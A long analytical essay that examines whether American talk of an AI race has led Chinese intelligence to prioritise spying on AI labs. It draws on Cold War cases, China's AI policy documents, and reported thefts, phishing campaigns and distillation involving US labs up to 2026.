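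Talk of a technology race often comes with restrictions on sales, and a country that can no longer buy a technology may steal it instead. Before 1980 the Soviet Union legally bought hundreds of tons of the high-grade silicon used to make chips. After Western governments restricted the sales, it kept getting silicon through illegal diversions. According to the CIA's *Soviet Acquisitions of Western Technology and Its National Security Implications* (1982), the state committee that oversaw technology purchases turned to Soviet intelligence when open or legal means failed. Chronik der Mauer, a German chronicle of the Berlin Wall, records that Vladimir Kryuchkov, the head of the KGB's foreign intelligence, responded to CoCom, the Western system of export controls, by calling for new intelligence resources to obtain high technology. In such cases the restriction itself creates the motive, with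 or without speeches, so it is easy to blame rhetoric by mistake. These cases also don't show that the controls were unwise, because smuggling is slower and less certain than buying.

The last effect is fear, which can justify spying to avoid being taken by surprise. In the early 1980s the KGB ran a programme called RYAN, after the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack, to look for signs that the West was about to strike first, though the West had no such plan. The US president's intelligence advisory board, PFIAB, later listed among the signs of Soviet alarm an urgent KGB requirement that gave politico-military intelligence the highest priority. The KGB also received funding for 300 new posts, according to East German notes described by Unredacted (2014), a blog on declassified documents. CIA's *A Cold War Conundrum* describes KGB officers abandoning caution and proper tradecraft while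 collecting indicators of an attack. RYAN is a well-documented case of fear leading a government to set an intelligence requirement, commit people and money to it, and tolerate more risk. It is much weaker evidence that speeches have this effect, because new American missiles and military exercises were frightening Soviet leaders at the same time.

Fear also changes what spies look for. The KGB wanted to know when an attack would come, which it could not learn from weapon blueprints. A government that feared a sudden American breakthrough in AI would likewise want labs' timetables and Washington's plans for using the breakthrough, perhaps more than it wanted model weights.

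### Did "Star Wars" bring more spies?

President Reagan's speech of 23 March 1983 seems to offer an ideal test of whether public statements raise an intelligence service's priorities. Reagan proposed a shield against nuclear missiles, which became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) and which the press called "Star Wars". He presented an unproven technology as the way to escape a mortal danger. The Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, responded four days later by accusing the United States of preparing a first strike, according to a declassified CIA article. If such statements do raise priorities, KGB requirements on missile defence should have increased after the speech.

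The archival evidence doesn't establish that Reagan's March 1983 speech on missile defence made the subject a higher priority for Soviet intelligence. Soviet bloc spies had been stealing American missile-defence research for years. Between 1971 and 1981 James Harper, an American electronics engineer, gave Polish intelligence dozens of documents on possible missile-defence programmes and related technology. RYAN, the KGB's effort to detect preparations for a nuclear attack, isn't evidence of an increase either. The KGB's "permanent operational assignment" on it to London officers is dated 17 February 1983, five weeks before the speech (National Security Archive, 2014). Even a longer list of missile-defence requirements in 1985 would prove little, because the Soviet Military-Industrial Commission (VPK) was increasing its intelligence requirements on all subjects by about 15 percent a year.

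Podvig (2013) used Soviet documents to reconstruct Moscow's response to the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). In 1983, Soviet politicians, the military and the defence industry showed no appreciation of the programme's scale, which is unsurprising because the United States didn't formally establish it until 1984. The Soviet Military-Industrial Commission (VPK) set up a panel under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov to assess lasers and other directed-energy weapons. The panel concluded that anyone was unlikely to deploy even prototypes before about 2000. The defence industry pressed ahead anyway and used the American programme to promote its own projects. In July 1985 it won approval for two large research programmes, one on ground-based defences and the other on space weapons, both made up mostly of existing projects.

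American weapons tests had a clearer effect than Reagan's speech. In 1984 the United States twice tested an air-launched anti-satellite missile. Two weeks after the second test, the Soviet government decided to develop a similar weapon. Podvig considers the decision a direct response to the American system and finds that the industry didn't try to present the Soviet weapon as an answer to SDI.

All of these were decisions about what to build. They don't show what the KGB was told to steal, and neither do the surviving security-service papers on SDI. A 1987 KGB message to its Bulgarian counterpart describes propaganda against the programme rather than collection on it. The KGB was spreading arguments among Western scientists that computer errors in a space-based shield could start a nuclear war. The Stasi had a training file on SDI, *Wissenswertes zum USA-Weltraumrüstungsprojekt "SDI"* (1986),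 based on a colloquium in Jena, but this shows only interest, not an order to recruit anyone.

The timing of such events can mislead. The CIA's *Paper Prepared in the Central Intelligence Agency* called Andropov's August 1983 proposal to ban space weapons the first Soviet arms control initiative related to SDI, but Podvig found that it mostly continued an older Soviet campaign. Missile defence therefore can't serve as an example of a speech that led to more spying, although a future release of KGB requirements could change that. There is better evidence for an intermediate step, in which people with projects to fund used the American claims even though Soviet experts discounted them.

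### What a service can learn without speeches

The main objection to this chain is that a capable service can judge a technology's value without politicians' help. It can buy access to the leading models, test them, read the published papers and compare prices. The Soviet record supports this. About 90 percent of the roughly 100,000 documents that the VPK's collectors acquired each year were unclassified, and the lists included at least 35 scientific conferences as sources. Soviet officials also compared every major project with the best Western technology before approving it. A government that works this way will notice a foreign lead by itself. If a lab's products are already on sale around the world, another speech about the AI race probably adds very little to a competent technical estimate.

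Speeches can still inform foreign analysts when the speaker knows about work that outsiders can't test. If a lab executive or an intelligence chief describes an unreleased model as a turning point, an analyst will reasonably take notice, while allowing for the speaker's interest in funding or sales. AGI is an extreme case because it has no price and no product to examine, so expert opinion is a larger share of the evidence. Statements can also reveal intentions that testing a model won't show, such as whether Washington plans to deny it to China or build it into weapons. Statements are more credible when the speaker gives something up to back them, as when a government forgoes billions in chip sales.

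The person who needs persuading may be a politician rather than a technical analyst. Politicians choose the top American intelligence priorities, and politicians elsewhere presumably have a say in theirs. They are more likely to have seen a speech than a machine-learning paper. An official who has wanted a bigger budget for years can cite an American call for a Manhattan Project to argue for one, much as Soviet weapons designers used SDI. In that case, rhetoric could raise a collection priority without changing any expert's view of the technology. Evidence of this would be in budgets and staffing, which China's intelligence services keep secret.

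## Whether American rhetoric changed how China values AI

There is good evidence that Chinese officials read what Americans publish about AI, but the evidence that these publications made them value the technology more is mixed. The public record contains almost nothing about whether the publications changed the orders Chinese officials give their spies.

Gregory Allen travelled to China four times in the second half of 2018 and met diplomats, military researchers and executives for *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (2019), a report by the think tank CNAS. He found that Chinese government organisations routinely translated, circulated and analysed American government and think tank reports on AI. Official Chinese reports on AI also often cited American national security think tanks. A 2018 lecture to China's top legislators, translated in DigiChina's *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are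 Hearing About AI Competition and Policy*, listed the United States first among countries with national AI strategies. Officials who followed American AI policy this closely very probably noticed an American call for a Manhattan Project for AI.

### Did AlphaGo and the White House prompt the 2017 plan?

In July 2017, China's State Council issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. The plan is the best-known example of possible foreign influence on how China values AI, and it is usually traced to two events in 2016. In March, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat the South Korean Go champion Lee Sedol, and more than 280 million people in China watched, according to the Asia Society. Later that year, the Obama administration published three reports on AI. Jeffrey Ding, who then studied Chinese AI at Oxford, told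 the journalist Alison DeNisco Rayome in *How China tried and failed to win the AI race* (2019) that Chinese web searches for "artificial intelligence" jumped after each event. Ding said the reports led some Chinese policymakers to think that the United States was much further ahead in planning for AI.

According to Quartz, two professors who had advised the Chinese government also told the New York Times that defeats at Go had influenced the plan. The plan looked much like the Obama reports. *China Is Using America's Own Plan to Dominate the Future* (2017) lists the common elements, including more long-term research funding, cooperation between government and companies, and a supply of trained people.

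The dates don't fit this account very well.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol |
| April 2016 | Three Chinese agencies issue a five-year robotics plan |
| May 2016 | The White House announces a committee and workshops on AI |
| By 1 September 2016 | China's science ministry has commissioned an AI strategy to 2030 |
| October 2016 | The White House publishes its first two reports |
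| May 2017 | AlphaGo beats the Chinese champion Ke Jie |
| July 2017 | The State Council publishes its plan |

The first American reports on AI can't have prompted China's decision to write a strategy for AI leadership by 2030, though the drafters had months to borrow from them. According to Fudan University's *Dean Feng was elected as the expert of the compilation group* (2016), the science ministry had already given the Chinese Academy of Engineering the job of drafting the strategy. The American reports came out about a month and a half later, by the timeline in Digitopoly's *What to Learn from US Govt Strategy on AI* (2016). The White House workshops and Lee's defeat were both early enough to have had some influence. But the robotics plan described by the Wilson Center (2017) came out only a month after Lee's match, so its drafters had probably started work before the match.

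The resemblance between the documents proves little. Almost any government that wanted an AI industry would pay for research and train engineers, and officials who have already decided to write a plan may copy the details from another.

Neither AlphaGo nor the Obama administration's AI reports were securitizing moves. AlphaGo was a company's demonstration, and the reports, such as *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, were ordinary policy papers. Elsa Kania, a specialist on the Chinese military, told DeNisco Rayome that Chinese readers took the reports as a sign that America was about to launch a major national strategy, which hadn't quite materialised by 2019. If calm policy papers can persuade a rival that a big programme is coming, softer language alone won't prevent the effect. Americans heard exaggerated accounts of China too. According to Transformer's *How Silicon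 Valley sold Washington an AI race*, OpenAI's Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project". One official later concluded that this claim was a sales pitch.

The plan contains the most direct evidence that other countries' policies mattered. The State Council wrote that "the world's major developed countries" were using AI to strengthen their competitiveness and protect their security, and that China must therefore make it a national strategy (DigiChina, *Full Translation*, 2017). This could be the real reason or just a justification, since ministries often cite foreign rivals when they want money. The opening pages also cite slower economic growth, an ageing population and the need to maintain social stability.

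### China's own reasons

The translators of China's 2017 AI plan thought its main purposes were domestic. In *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017), Rogier Creemers calls it "not a moonshot" but a long wish list from a bureaucracy that still thinks in terms of central planning. Officials wanted AI to hold down healthcare costs, improve city transport and make civil servants more accountable. Paul Triolo and Graham Webster add that the science ministry had been losing influence, and the plan gave it a new office and a role in almost everything. New America's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* notes that Chinese technology companies had invested heavily in AI well before the government set any targets.

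Zeng (2021), in *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China*, applies securitization theory to official Chinese statements and argues that the central government has been securitizing AI to mobilise a domestic audience of local governments, companies, intellectuals and the general public. China's leaders need provincial officials to spend money and companies to take part, though they don't need a legislature's votes in the way an American president does. Zeng attributes the security language mainly to old anxieties about Chinese technology and the Communist Party's need to protect its rule, but thinks tension between the great powers also encourages it. Zeng warns that securitizing AI could hurt China's AI industry by turning it inward.

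On this account, an official who wants a province to build data centres might quote an American senator without believing that AGI is near.

In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) compared official texts from the European Union, the United States and China from 2023 to 2025. They recorded which terms appeared together within a sliding 15-word window in each set of texts, and scored each pair by normalised pointwise mutual information, log[p(x,y)/(p(x)p(y))] divided by −log p(x,y), where p is the share of windows that contain the word or the pair. A score of 0 means two words appear together as often as chance would predict, and 1 means they never appear apart.

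The word closest to "safety" was "health" (0.517) in the European texts and "robustness" (0.383) in the American texts. In the Chinese texts, the word closest to *anquan*, which means both safety and security, was "stability" (0.242). The most influential Chinese terms, measured by their links to other well-connected terms, concerned generated content and its labelling. Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments use the same vocabulary to regulate different things, and that China uses it to regulate social order.

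The American result is very fragile because "robustness" appears in just 15 windows, the number a single use would produce. "Stability" appears in 135 Chinese windows, or at least nine uses, so that result is somewhat firmer. Part of the Chinese finding comes from the language, because a text that uses *anquan* can't easily separate safety from security. Regulators don't discuss espionage in labelling rules, so the texts could not have revealed much about foreign targets. The comparison does support Zeng on one point. Much of what Chinese regulators call AI security concerns what people see online, and the Party would worry about that whatever Americans said.

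American sanctions and products have had a clearer effect on how China values AI than American speeches have. In 2018, export restrictions nearly bankrupted the Chinese telecoms company ZTE. According to CNAS, Tan Tieniu of the Chinese Academy of Sciences then told senior Chinese leaders that the ban showed why China needed its own core technologies. Allen thought self-reliance was an old Chinese goal that had become more urgent. *ChatGPT as a security threat* (Zeng 2025) describes a similar shock from ChatGPT, whose success made Chinese officials worry about both falling behind and losing ideological control. Officials could have drawn these lessons without believing what American politicians said about AGI.

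### The case for not waking China

Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* predicted that the Chinese government would "take note" of AGI as capabilities and investment grew, and argued that America should therefore lock down its labs and race. The political commentator Richard Hanania replied that the essay could help bring about the Chinese effort it predicted. Aschenbrenner had acknowledged this trade-off in a podcast interview, and hoped that more Americans than Chinese would read the essay.

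Hanania thinks this hope misses how ideas spread. Political scientists distinguish a "logic of consequences", in which officials work out what would best serve their goals, from a "logic of appropriateness", in which they look to their peers. If Chinese officials mostly follow their peers, it hardly matters whether Xi Jinping reads Aschenbrenner. The danger is that American policymakers will start treating AI as primarily a security matter and Chinese officials will copy them. For the sake of argument, Hanania accepts Aschenbrenner's forecast of superintelligence by about 2027, which makes even a short delay valuable. This reasoning favors securing the labs quietly.

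Hanania's main evidence is an analogy with biotechnology. China restricted genetic engineering more tightly than America did, although some Western enthusiasts had thought it lacked Western scruples and would use the technology to breed cleverer citizens. A Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui, who had created the first gene-edited babies, to three years in prison after an outcry from Western ethicists. This suggests that Chinese officials care what foreigners consider normal. But foreign attitudes encouraged restraint here, and Hanania can only guess that Western talk of a genetic arms race would have started a Chinese programme.

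The analogy also fits AI badly, because the Chinese government already took AI seriously by 2018. According to CNAS, Xi led a Politburo study session on AI that October and told colleagues that China must hold the high ground in core AI technologies. Hanania's argument can still apply to AGI in particular, which Chinese plans had treated much less seriously.

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, reached a similar conclusion after a two-week trip to China. In *Why a US AI 'Manhattan Project' could backfire*, he writes that he asked people there what might make the government take AGI seriously. Most said they didn't know. One suggestion was that a high-profile project led by the American state would do it fastest, especially if its stated goal was American dominance. Todd inferred that calls for such a project, like the one from the congressional commission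 in 2024, could easily defeat their own purpose.

This is a useful hypothesis but weak evidence. The conversations were informal, and the important answer was one suggestion among many admissions of ignorance. Even a well-connected Chinese researcher might not know what would influence the Politburo, let alone the Ministry of State Security.

Staying quiet would also help only for a limited time. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern points out in *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races* that once America demonstrated AGI, other countries would know it was possible and would hurry to borrow, steal or imitate it. Staying quiet might gain America a year or two before that happened, which could be worth a lot, but mainly if the labs used the time to improve their security.

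### After Washington called for a race

The commission's request of November 2024, the AI Action Plan of July 2025 and the launch of the Genesis Mission in November 2025 all used the language of a race or a Manhattan Project, so they offer a rough test of Todd's hypothesis. If such language were enough to make Beijing take AGI seriously, some sign of a Chinese crash programme might have appeared by 2026.

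The public signs mostly suggest that American rhetoric did not change how China values AI. China's AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive national AI strategy, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer, and gives priority to spreading AI through existing industries. The five-year plan released in March 2026 has one cautious line about exploring "development paths" for general AI. The government also had not moved to concentrate computing power in one place, which a state AGI project would probably require. Some American hawks think that China has already learned from the original Manhattan Project, but The National Interest's *China Is Winning the AI Race With America's Own Manhattan Project Lessons* (2025) identifies those lessons as talent and steady research funding, which are very different from a crash programme.

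This counts against a strong version of the "do not wake them" argument, which holds that talk alone would set off a Chinese AGI project. It doesn't refute Todd, because Todd's source was referring to an actual state-led project, which the United States has never built. A secret Chinese programme might also leave few public traces.

DeepSeek makes the test harder to interpret. The company released its R1 model in January 2025, two months after the commission's report and six months before the Action Plan, so either DeepSeek or the rhetoric could explain a change in Chinese policy that year. DeepSeek probably influenced Chinese leaders more, because it showed them that a domestic company could get close to the frontier, which American speeches could not. Its effect on the value of American secrets to China is unclear. Strong Chinese labs can make better use of a stolen training method, but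 they have less need to steal it if their own researchers are likely to find it.

The closest thing to direct testimony about the effect of American rhetoric comes from the World AI Conference in Shanghai, which Samm Sacks, an American researcher, was attending when the Action Plan came out. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant said the plan's opening line, which declares a race for "global dominance", made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is a single anonymous remark, relayed by a critic of the race framing, but the effect it describes is plausible. American rhetoric could help opponents of safety guardrails in China without providing any new information about AI.

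*Mandate of AI* recounts that by the spring of 2026 Chinese regulators had also blocked Meta's $2 billion purchase of Manus, a start-up that makes autonomous AI agents. Refusing a sale of that size costs money, so it is better evidence than a speech that Beijing wants to keep AI companies in Chinese hands. It doesn't show whether American talk of a race influenced the decision.

Chinese officials now reply to American statements often and quickly. In September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation of American models. China's Commerce Ministry called the accusation groundless and said Washington wanted to monopolize the AI industry, according to *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026). A few days later Anthropic's chief executive,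 Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for a global slowdown and warning that a Chinese lead in AI would be gravely dangerous. The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" the next day, and the following Monday a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition".

These replies show that Chinese officials were listening, but they reveal little about how much those officials value American models. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026) reported that Guo also said AI mattered for the well-being of all humanity. Another spokesperson, Mao Ning, had said much the same in June in response to Western coverage of AI rivalry, according to Global Times' *AI should not be owned by major countries* (2026). The message looks like a standing position meant for foreign audiences.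 It is also an attempt to desecuritize AI abroad, although the same government has been securitizing it at home if Zeng is right.

The head of the Ministry of State Security also published an article on AI around this time that called for faster work on a system for managing AI security risks. The ministry's leadership is clearly paying attention to AI, but the quoted passage is about protecting China from AI risks and doesn't show what the ministry's officers want from American labs.

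### From a higher estimate to a spy's orders

Grace Werner writes in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* (2024) that American companies address their warnings to Washington, but that China "is an audience too". Werner argues that if Chinese leaders came to believe that falling behind in AI meant permanent subjugation, they would have every reason to catch up, possibly by stealing model weights. The conclusion follows from the premise, but Werner offers no evidence that Chinese leaders accepted the premise or ordered any theft because of it.

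Public accounts of earlier Chinese technology theft suggest that Chinese spies had reasons to want American AI long before anyone in Washington called for a race to AGI. Allen describes a state-owned company's attempt to steal American memory-chip technology and concludes that its main motive was to make China's chip industry more competitive. Creemers and colleagues note that China has bought, borrowed and sometimes stolen foreign know-how since Deng Xiaoping came to power in the late 1970s. If American statements do affect the spies' orders, they may do so through industrial plans, as when the State Council cited other countries' strategies to justify its own. The 2017 plan called for drawing on "international innovation resources", but the methods Kania lists are foreign acquisitions, research centres abroad and recruitment of experts, all of which can be legal.

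An increase in spying on AI labs since 2022 could be a response to American rhetoric or to the labs' products, which improved enormously over the same years. The choice of targets would be more informative. Any competent engineer would want the weights and training methods regardless of the rhetoric, but a spy who looked for Washington's plans for a national AGI project would probably be following up on something Americans had said.

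## What the record of spying on AI labs shows

Public accounts describe only a handful of attempts to spy on AI labs or the people around them, and a jury has confirmed just one, which began before ChatGPT existed. In one other case, the hackers seem to have wanted to know what the US government was planning, as a spy who had listened to American speeches might.

The table lists these operations alongside the warnings, restrictions and new models of the same period. The "state link" column shows whether anyone has shown that a foreign government was involved. The table includes distillation for comparison, although those accused of it are companies copying a product, not intelligence services.

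| Period | Operation | Actor | State link | Warnings, restrictions and releases nearby |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2022 to spring 2023 | Linwei Ding copies Google's AI files | Individual | Intent to benefit China proved; role of Chinese intelligence alleged | NSCAI report (March 2021), US chip controls (October 2022), ChatGPT (November 2022) |
| Early 2023 | Intruder reads OpenAI's internal forum | Unknown; OpenAI believed it was an individual | Unknown | ChatGPT (November 2022), GPT-4 (March 2023) |
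| May 2024 | Phishing of people tied to one American AI organisation | Unknown; Chinese-speaking hackers | Unknown | Reported plan to limit Chinese access to AI (May 2024), Aschenbrenner's essay (June 2024) |
| 2024, disclosed in October | Phishing of OpenAI staff | Suspected state service | Alleged | OpenAI blocks access from China (July 2024), call for a Manhattan Project (November 2024) |
| Since at least late 2024 | Distillation of American models | Companies | Government awareness alleged | DeepSeek's R1 (January 2025), AI Action Plan (July 2025) |
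| February and July 2026 | Hackers impersonate AI insiders to phish policy experts | Suspected state service | Alleged | White House memo on distillation and Claude Mythos Preview (both April 2026) |
| September 2026 | Recording device in an OpenAI conference room | Individual, who has pleaded not guilty | Unknown; no spying charge | Federal warning on distillation (8 September), "Super Intelligence" order (29 September) |

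Most of these operations came within a few months of both a warning from Washington and a new model, so the dates alone can't show which of the two mattered to the spies.

### Thefts and attempted thefts

In January 2026 a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Ding took more than two thousand pages, according to *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, testimony to a House committee by Mahmood (2026) of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials. The pages included details of how Google runs its AI data centres. The one theft that prosecutors have proved therefore did not involve model weights.

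In American law, economic espionage means stealing a trade secret while intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government or its agents. Prosecutors don't have to show that that government asked for it. Mahmood says that an encounter with Chinese intelligence officers prompted the thefts. But when the Justice Department announced the indictment in March 2024, it described a more commercial scheme, in which Ding stole from Google while secretly affiliated with Chinese AI companies. Ding told a WeChat group that "we just need to replicate and upgrade" Google's computing platform, and then develop one suited to China's national conditions. This reads more like a business pitch than a report to a handler, though Ding could have written both.

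Ding began copying files in May 2022, five months before the United States imposed its first sweeping controls on AI chips and more than two years before a congressional commission proposed a Manhattan Project for AI. The NSCAI had already warned about losing to China, so American alarm could in principle have played some part. The simpler explanation is that Chinese companies and officials wanted this technology, and Ding saw an opportunity.

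Early in 2023 an intruder got into an online forum where OpenAI's employees discussed their work, and took details of how the company designed its technology. The New York Times, which first reported the breach in July 2024, said the intruder didn't reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told the staff in April 2023 but didn't tell the public or the FBI, because they believed the intruder was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. They may have been right, but OpenAI was poorly placed to know without asking the FBI to investigate.

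The next known attempt came in May 2024. Axios' *Artificial intelligence experts are under cyberattack* (2024) reports that a Chinese-speaking group sent malicious AI-themed emails to fewer than ten people, all connected to one leading American AI organisation. Proofpoint, the security firm that reported the emails, noted that they coincided with a Reuters story of 8 May about American plans to limit Chinese access to generative AI. The firm suggested that if China could no longer get the technology openly, its hackers might target people with inside knowledge.

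In this case, unusually, the investigator, Proofpoint, connected an American policy to an attack on people at an AI lab, but the connection is a guess based on two dates. Hackers who hand-pick ten experts have to identify them, write a convincing message and set up servers, and a week is a short time for that unless the group already had its list. The policy Proofpoint had in mind was also a restriction that would have real effects in China, which is different from a speech about national survival.

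In October 2024 OpenAI disclosed that suspected Chinese hackers had sent malicious emails to OpenAI staff, and said its defences had stopped them. Mahmood calls the group Diplomatic Specter. OpenAI called it SweetSpecter, almost the same name Proofpoint gave the hackers in the May campaign, so the two reports may describe the same campaign. With so few cases, counting one campaign twice would visibly change any trend.

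### The recording device at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026 OpenAI found a recording device wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a conference room television. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) gives the FBI's account. Cameras had recorded Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at the company, about six times that month near the room, which he was not authorized to use. OpenAI then put a camera in the room and filmed him checking behind the television. The FBI arrested him on 9 October, and prosecutors charged him with intercepting oral communications. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. He pleaded not guilty on 6 November, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026).

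Nobody has established that a foreign government was involved. In an October filing, prosecutors said Alfozan had been in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who had tried several times to recruit him for an AI project in Saudi Arabia. Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026) reports that prosecutors left open whether he wanted to improve his own business prospects, help a foreign government, or both. According to 凤凰网, they also told the court that the Saudi government had originally paid for one-way tickets home for his wife and baby. The recruitment attempts and the tickets are consistent with spying, but also with other explanations.

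The judge released him on $1 million bail on 24 November, citing insufficient evidence that he was spying for Saudi Arabia, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. His lawyer had argued that prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or acting as a foreign agent. Prosecutors replied that the defence was wrong to assume their investigation was complete, according to CNBC reporting relayed in Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). It is too early to count this case as foreign espionage.

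### Hackers who wanted to know about policy

In February 2026 someone posing as a senior Anthropic employee emailed an AI policy analyst at an American think tank, asking for feedback on the military use of Claude, Anthropic's model. In July similar emails used the name of Lynne Parker, a former senior White House technology official, and later that of Heidi Crebo-Rediker, an economist who had worked at the State Department. The emails invited experts to join an AI policy committee that didn't exist, or to help with a Senate report on export controls. Proofpoint's *Hallucinating Credibility* (2026) attributes the July emails to a group the firm calls TA419 and considers aligned with China.

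Mascellino (2026) explains in *China-Linked Hackers Impersonate AI Experts to Target US Policy* that the first message was harmless and that the hackers sent a link only to people who replied. The link led to a fake login page, which passed whatever the victim typed to Microsoft in real time. The password and one-time code therefore worked as usual, and the hackers kept a copy of the logged-in session.

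The suspected Chinese hackers approached fewer than ten people. Proofpoint took the choice of targets as a sign that the hackers were interested in how America makes AI policy rather than in stealing technology (Stan, 2026, *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says*). China has repeatedly denied American accusations of hacking.

This case fits the idea that public debate attracts spies better than any other. The hackers used subjects that Washington was arguing about as bait, and no one could learn about a future export control by testing a model. But TA419 had been phishing think tanks, defence contractors, universities and law firms since at least April 2025, and Proofpoint regards the AI emails as an extension of the group's older interest in defence, energy and foreign policy. Once chip controls became a large part of American foreign policy, a spy assigned to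 that subject would have to follow AI, however officials described the controls. The targets also worked outside the labs, and the hackers didn't need to break into Anthropic to use its name to gain their trust.

Another group, TA415, made a similar move in 2025, when it began impersonating people involved in US-China policy. It operates through a private contractor in Chengdu that works for the Chinese government. Proofpoint, quoted by SecurityWeek, says that many of the group's targets matched known Chinese collection priorities, and calls the timing "particularly noteworthy" because economic relations between the two countries were changing. Both cases suggest that Chinese collectors follow Washington's agenda fairly closely, but they can't show whether alarmed language raises a subject's priority any faster than a new tariff or export rule does.

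### Distillation by companies

On 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of extracting capabilities from American AI models. According to MeriTalk, the agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and said the companies had taken billions of tokens (the word fragments that models process) from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The companies allegedly spread their requests across many accounts and platforms.

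The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew about the distillation, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). That headline names China as the thief, but the NSA's title for the advisory refers to "China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies". The difference matters because a government can know what its companies are doing without having ordered it. According to CyberScoop, the agencies also inferred from the scale of the effort that distillation was a critical part of China's industrial policy. Scale is weak evidence of state direction, because six competing companies, each trying to catch up cheaply, could produce the same volume on their own.

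Distillation is also an ordinary technique. Helen Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that Google distils its larger Gemini models into the cheaper Flash versions, and that academics commonly distil commercial models for research. The American companies object to fake accounts and to customers who break the terms of service by training rival models. Anthropic says that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy legitimate customer could exceed, and this helps explain why the companies find distillation hard to stop.

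Some of the evidence against particular companies is weaker than it looks. Mahmood notes that DeepSeek's V3 model often identified itself as ChatGPT. This is consistent with distillation, but by then the web contained a lot of text written by ChatGPT, and training on that text could produce the same behavior.

Distillation shows that Chinese companies value American models. It is poor evidence of what Chinese spies have been ordered to do. It is also poor evidence that American political rhetoric made the models seem more valuable, because an engineer who uses Claude every day can judge its value directly.

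### Claims that spies already have everything

Some people in the industry say that foreign spies have "fully penetrated" the labs. In March 2024 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called American labs the "security equivalent of Swiss cheese", and Elon Musk agreed that a state could easily steal OpenAI's intellectual property. Andreessen was mocking OpenAI's turn towards secrecy, and Musk was suing the company (Hetzner 2024, *Marc Andreessen says OpenAI is the ‘security equivalent of swiss cheese’*). Mahmood repeats a claim from the consultancy Gladstone AI that insiders believe states regularly steal frontier weights. Gladstone AI also reported a joke among researchers at one lab that the lab should call itself the leading Chinese AI lab.

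These are opinions, and none of these people describes a particular theft. They may still be right that theft would be easy, since copying a file leaves the original in place and the owner may never notice.

The performance of Chinese models gives a little evidence against the strongest version of the claim. Mahmood cites an estimate that they have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average since 2023. If Chinese companies received every American model as soon as it was finished, their own best models should trail by much less. But an intelligence service might keep stolen weights for its own use, in which case the gap would not be evidence either way. Mahmood argues that independent research would be very unlikely to produce such a steady lag, while distillation naturally would. But Chinese engineers read the same published papers as American ones, and a persistent shortage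 of chips would hold them back by a fairly constant amount, so the lag could also be steady without distillation.

### Four other explanations

Reports of spying on AI labs have become more frequent since 2022, as has American talk of an AI race. The talk may not have caused the increase, because over the same years the models improved, legal access to them shrank, the labs got better at noticing attacks, and both companies and officials acquired reasons to publicise them.

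The most obvious alternative explanation is that the models became more valuable. A foreign government had much more to gain from stealing a frontier model in 2026 than in 2021, regardless of what anyone in Washington said. The intrusion into OpenAI's forum came within months of ChatGPT's release, when hundreds of millions of people were discovering what the company could do. If an intelligence service was responsible, it did not need a congressional commission to identify OpenAI as a target.

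Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview shows how a company can draw attention to a secret without mentioning an AI race. In April 2026 it announced the model but withheld it from general release, citing a leap in hacking ability, and let selected organisations use it to secure their own software. A foreign intelligence officer could infer that the model was unusually good at hacking, which intelligence services do every day, and that Anthropic believed this strongly enough to forgo sales. The officer couldn't buy access, but each organisation with access was another possible route to the model.

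The research group Epoch AI later reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It estimated that the model was about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting software flaws, but said its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. Even this more modest assessment would interest an intelligence service that employs hackers. Anthropic could hardly have avoided sending the signal, because a normal release would have given attackers the model, and silence would have left software companies less time to fix their flaws. In June it released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, with safeguards, which let outsiders judge much of the technology directly.

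No public case connects a spy to Mythos. A case that spring would have been hard to interpret because the White House was raising political tensions at the same time. On 23 April, it accused mostly China-based actors of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American models, Axios reported in *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

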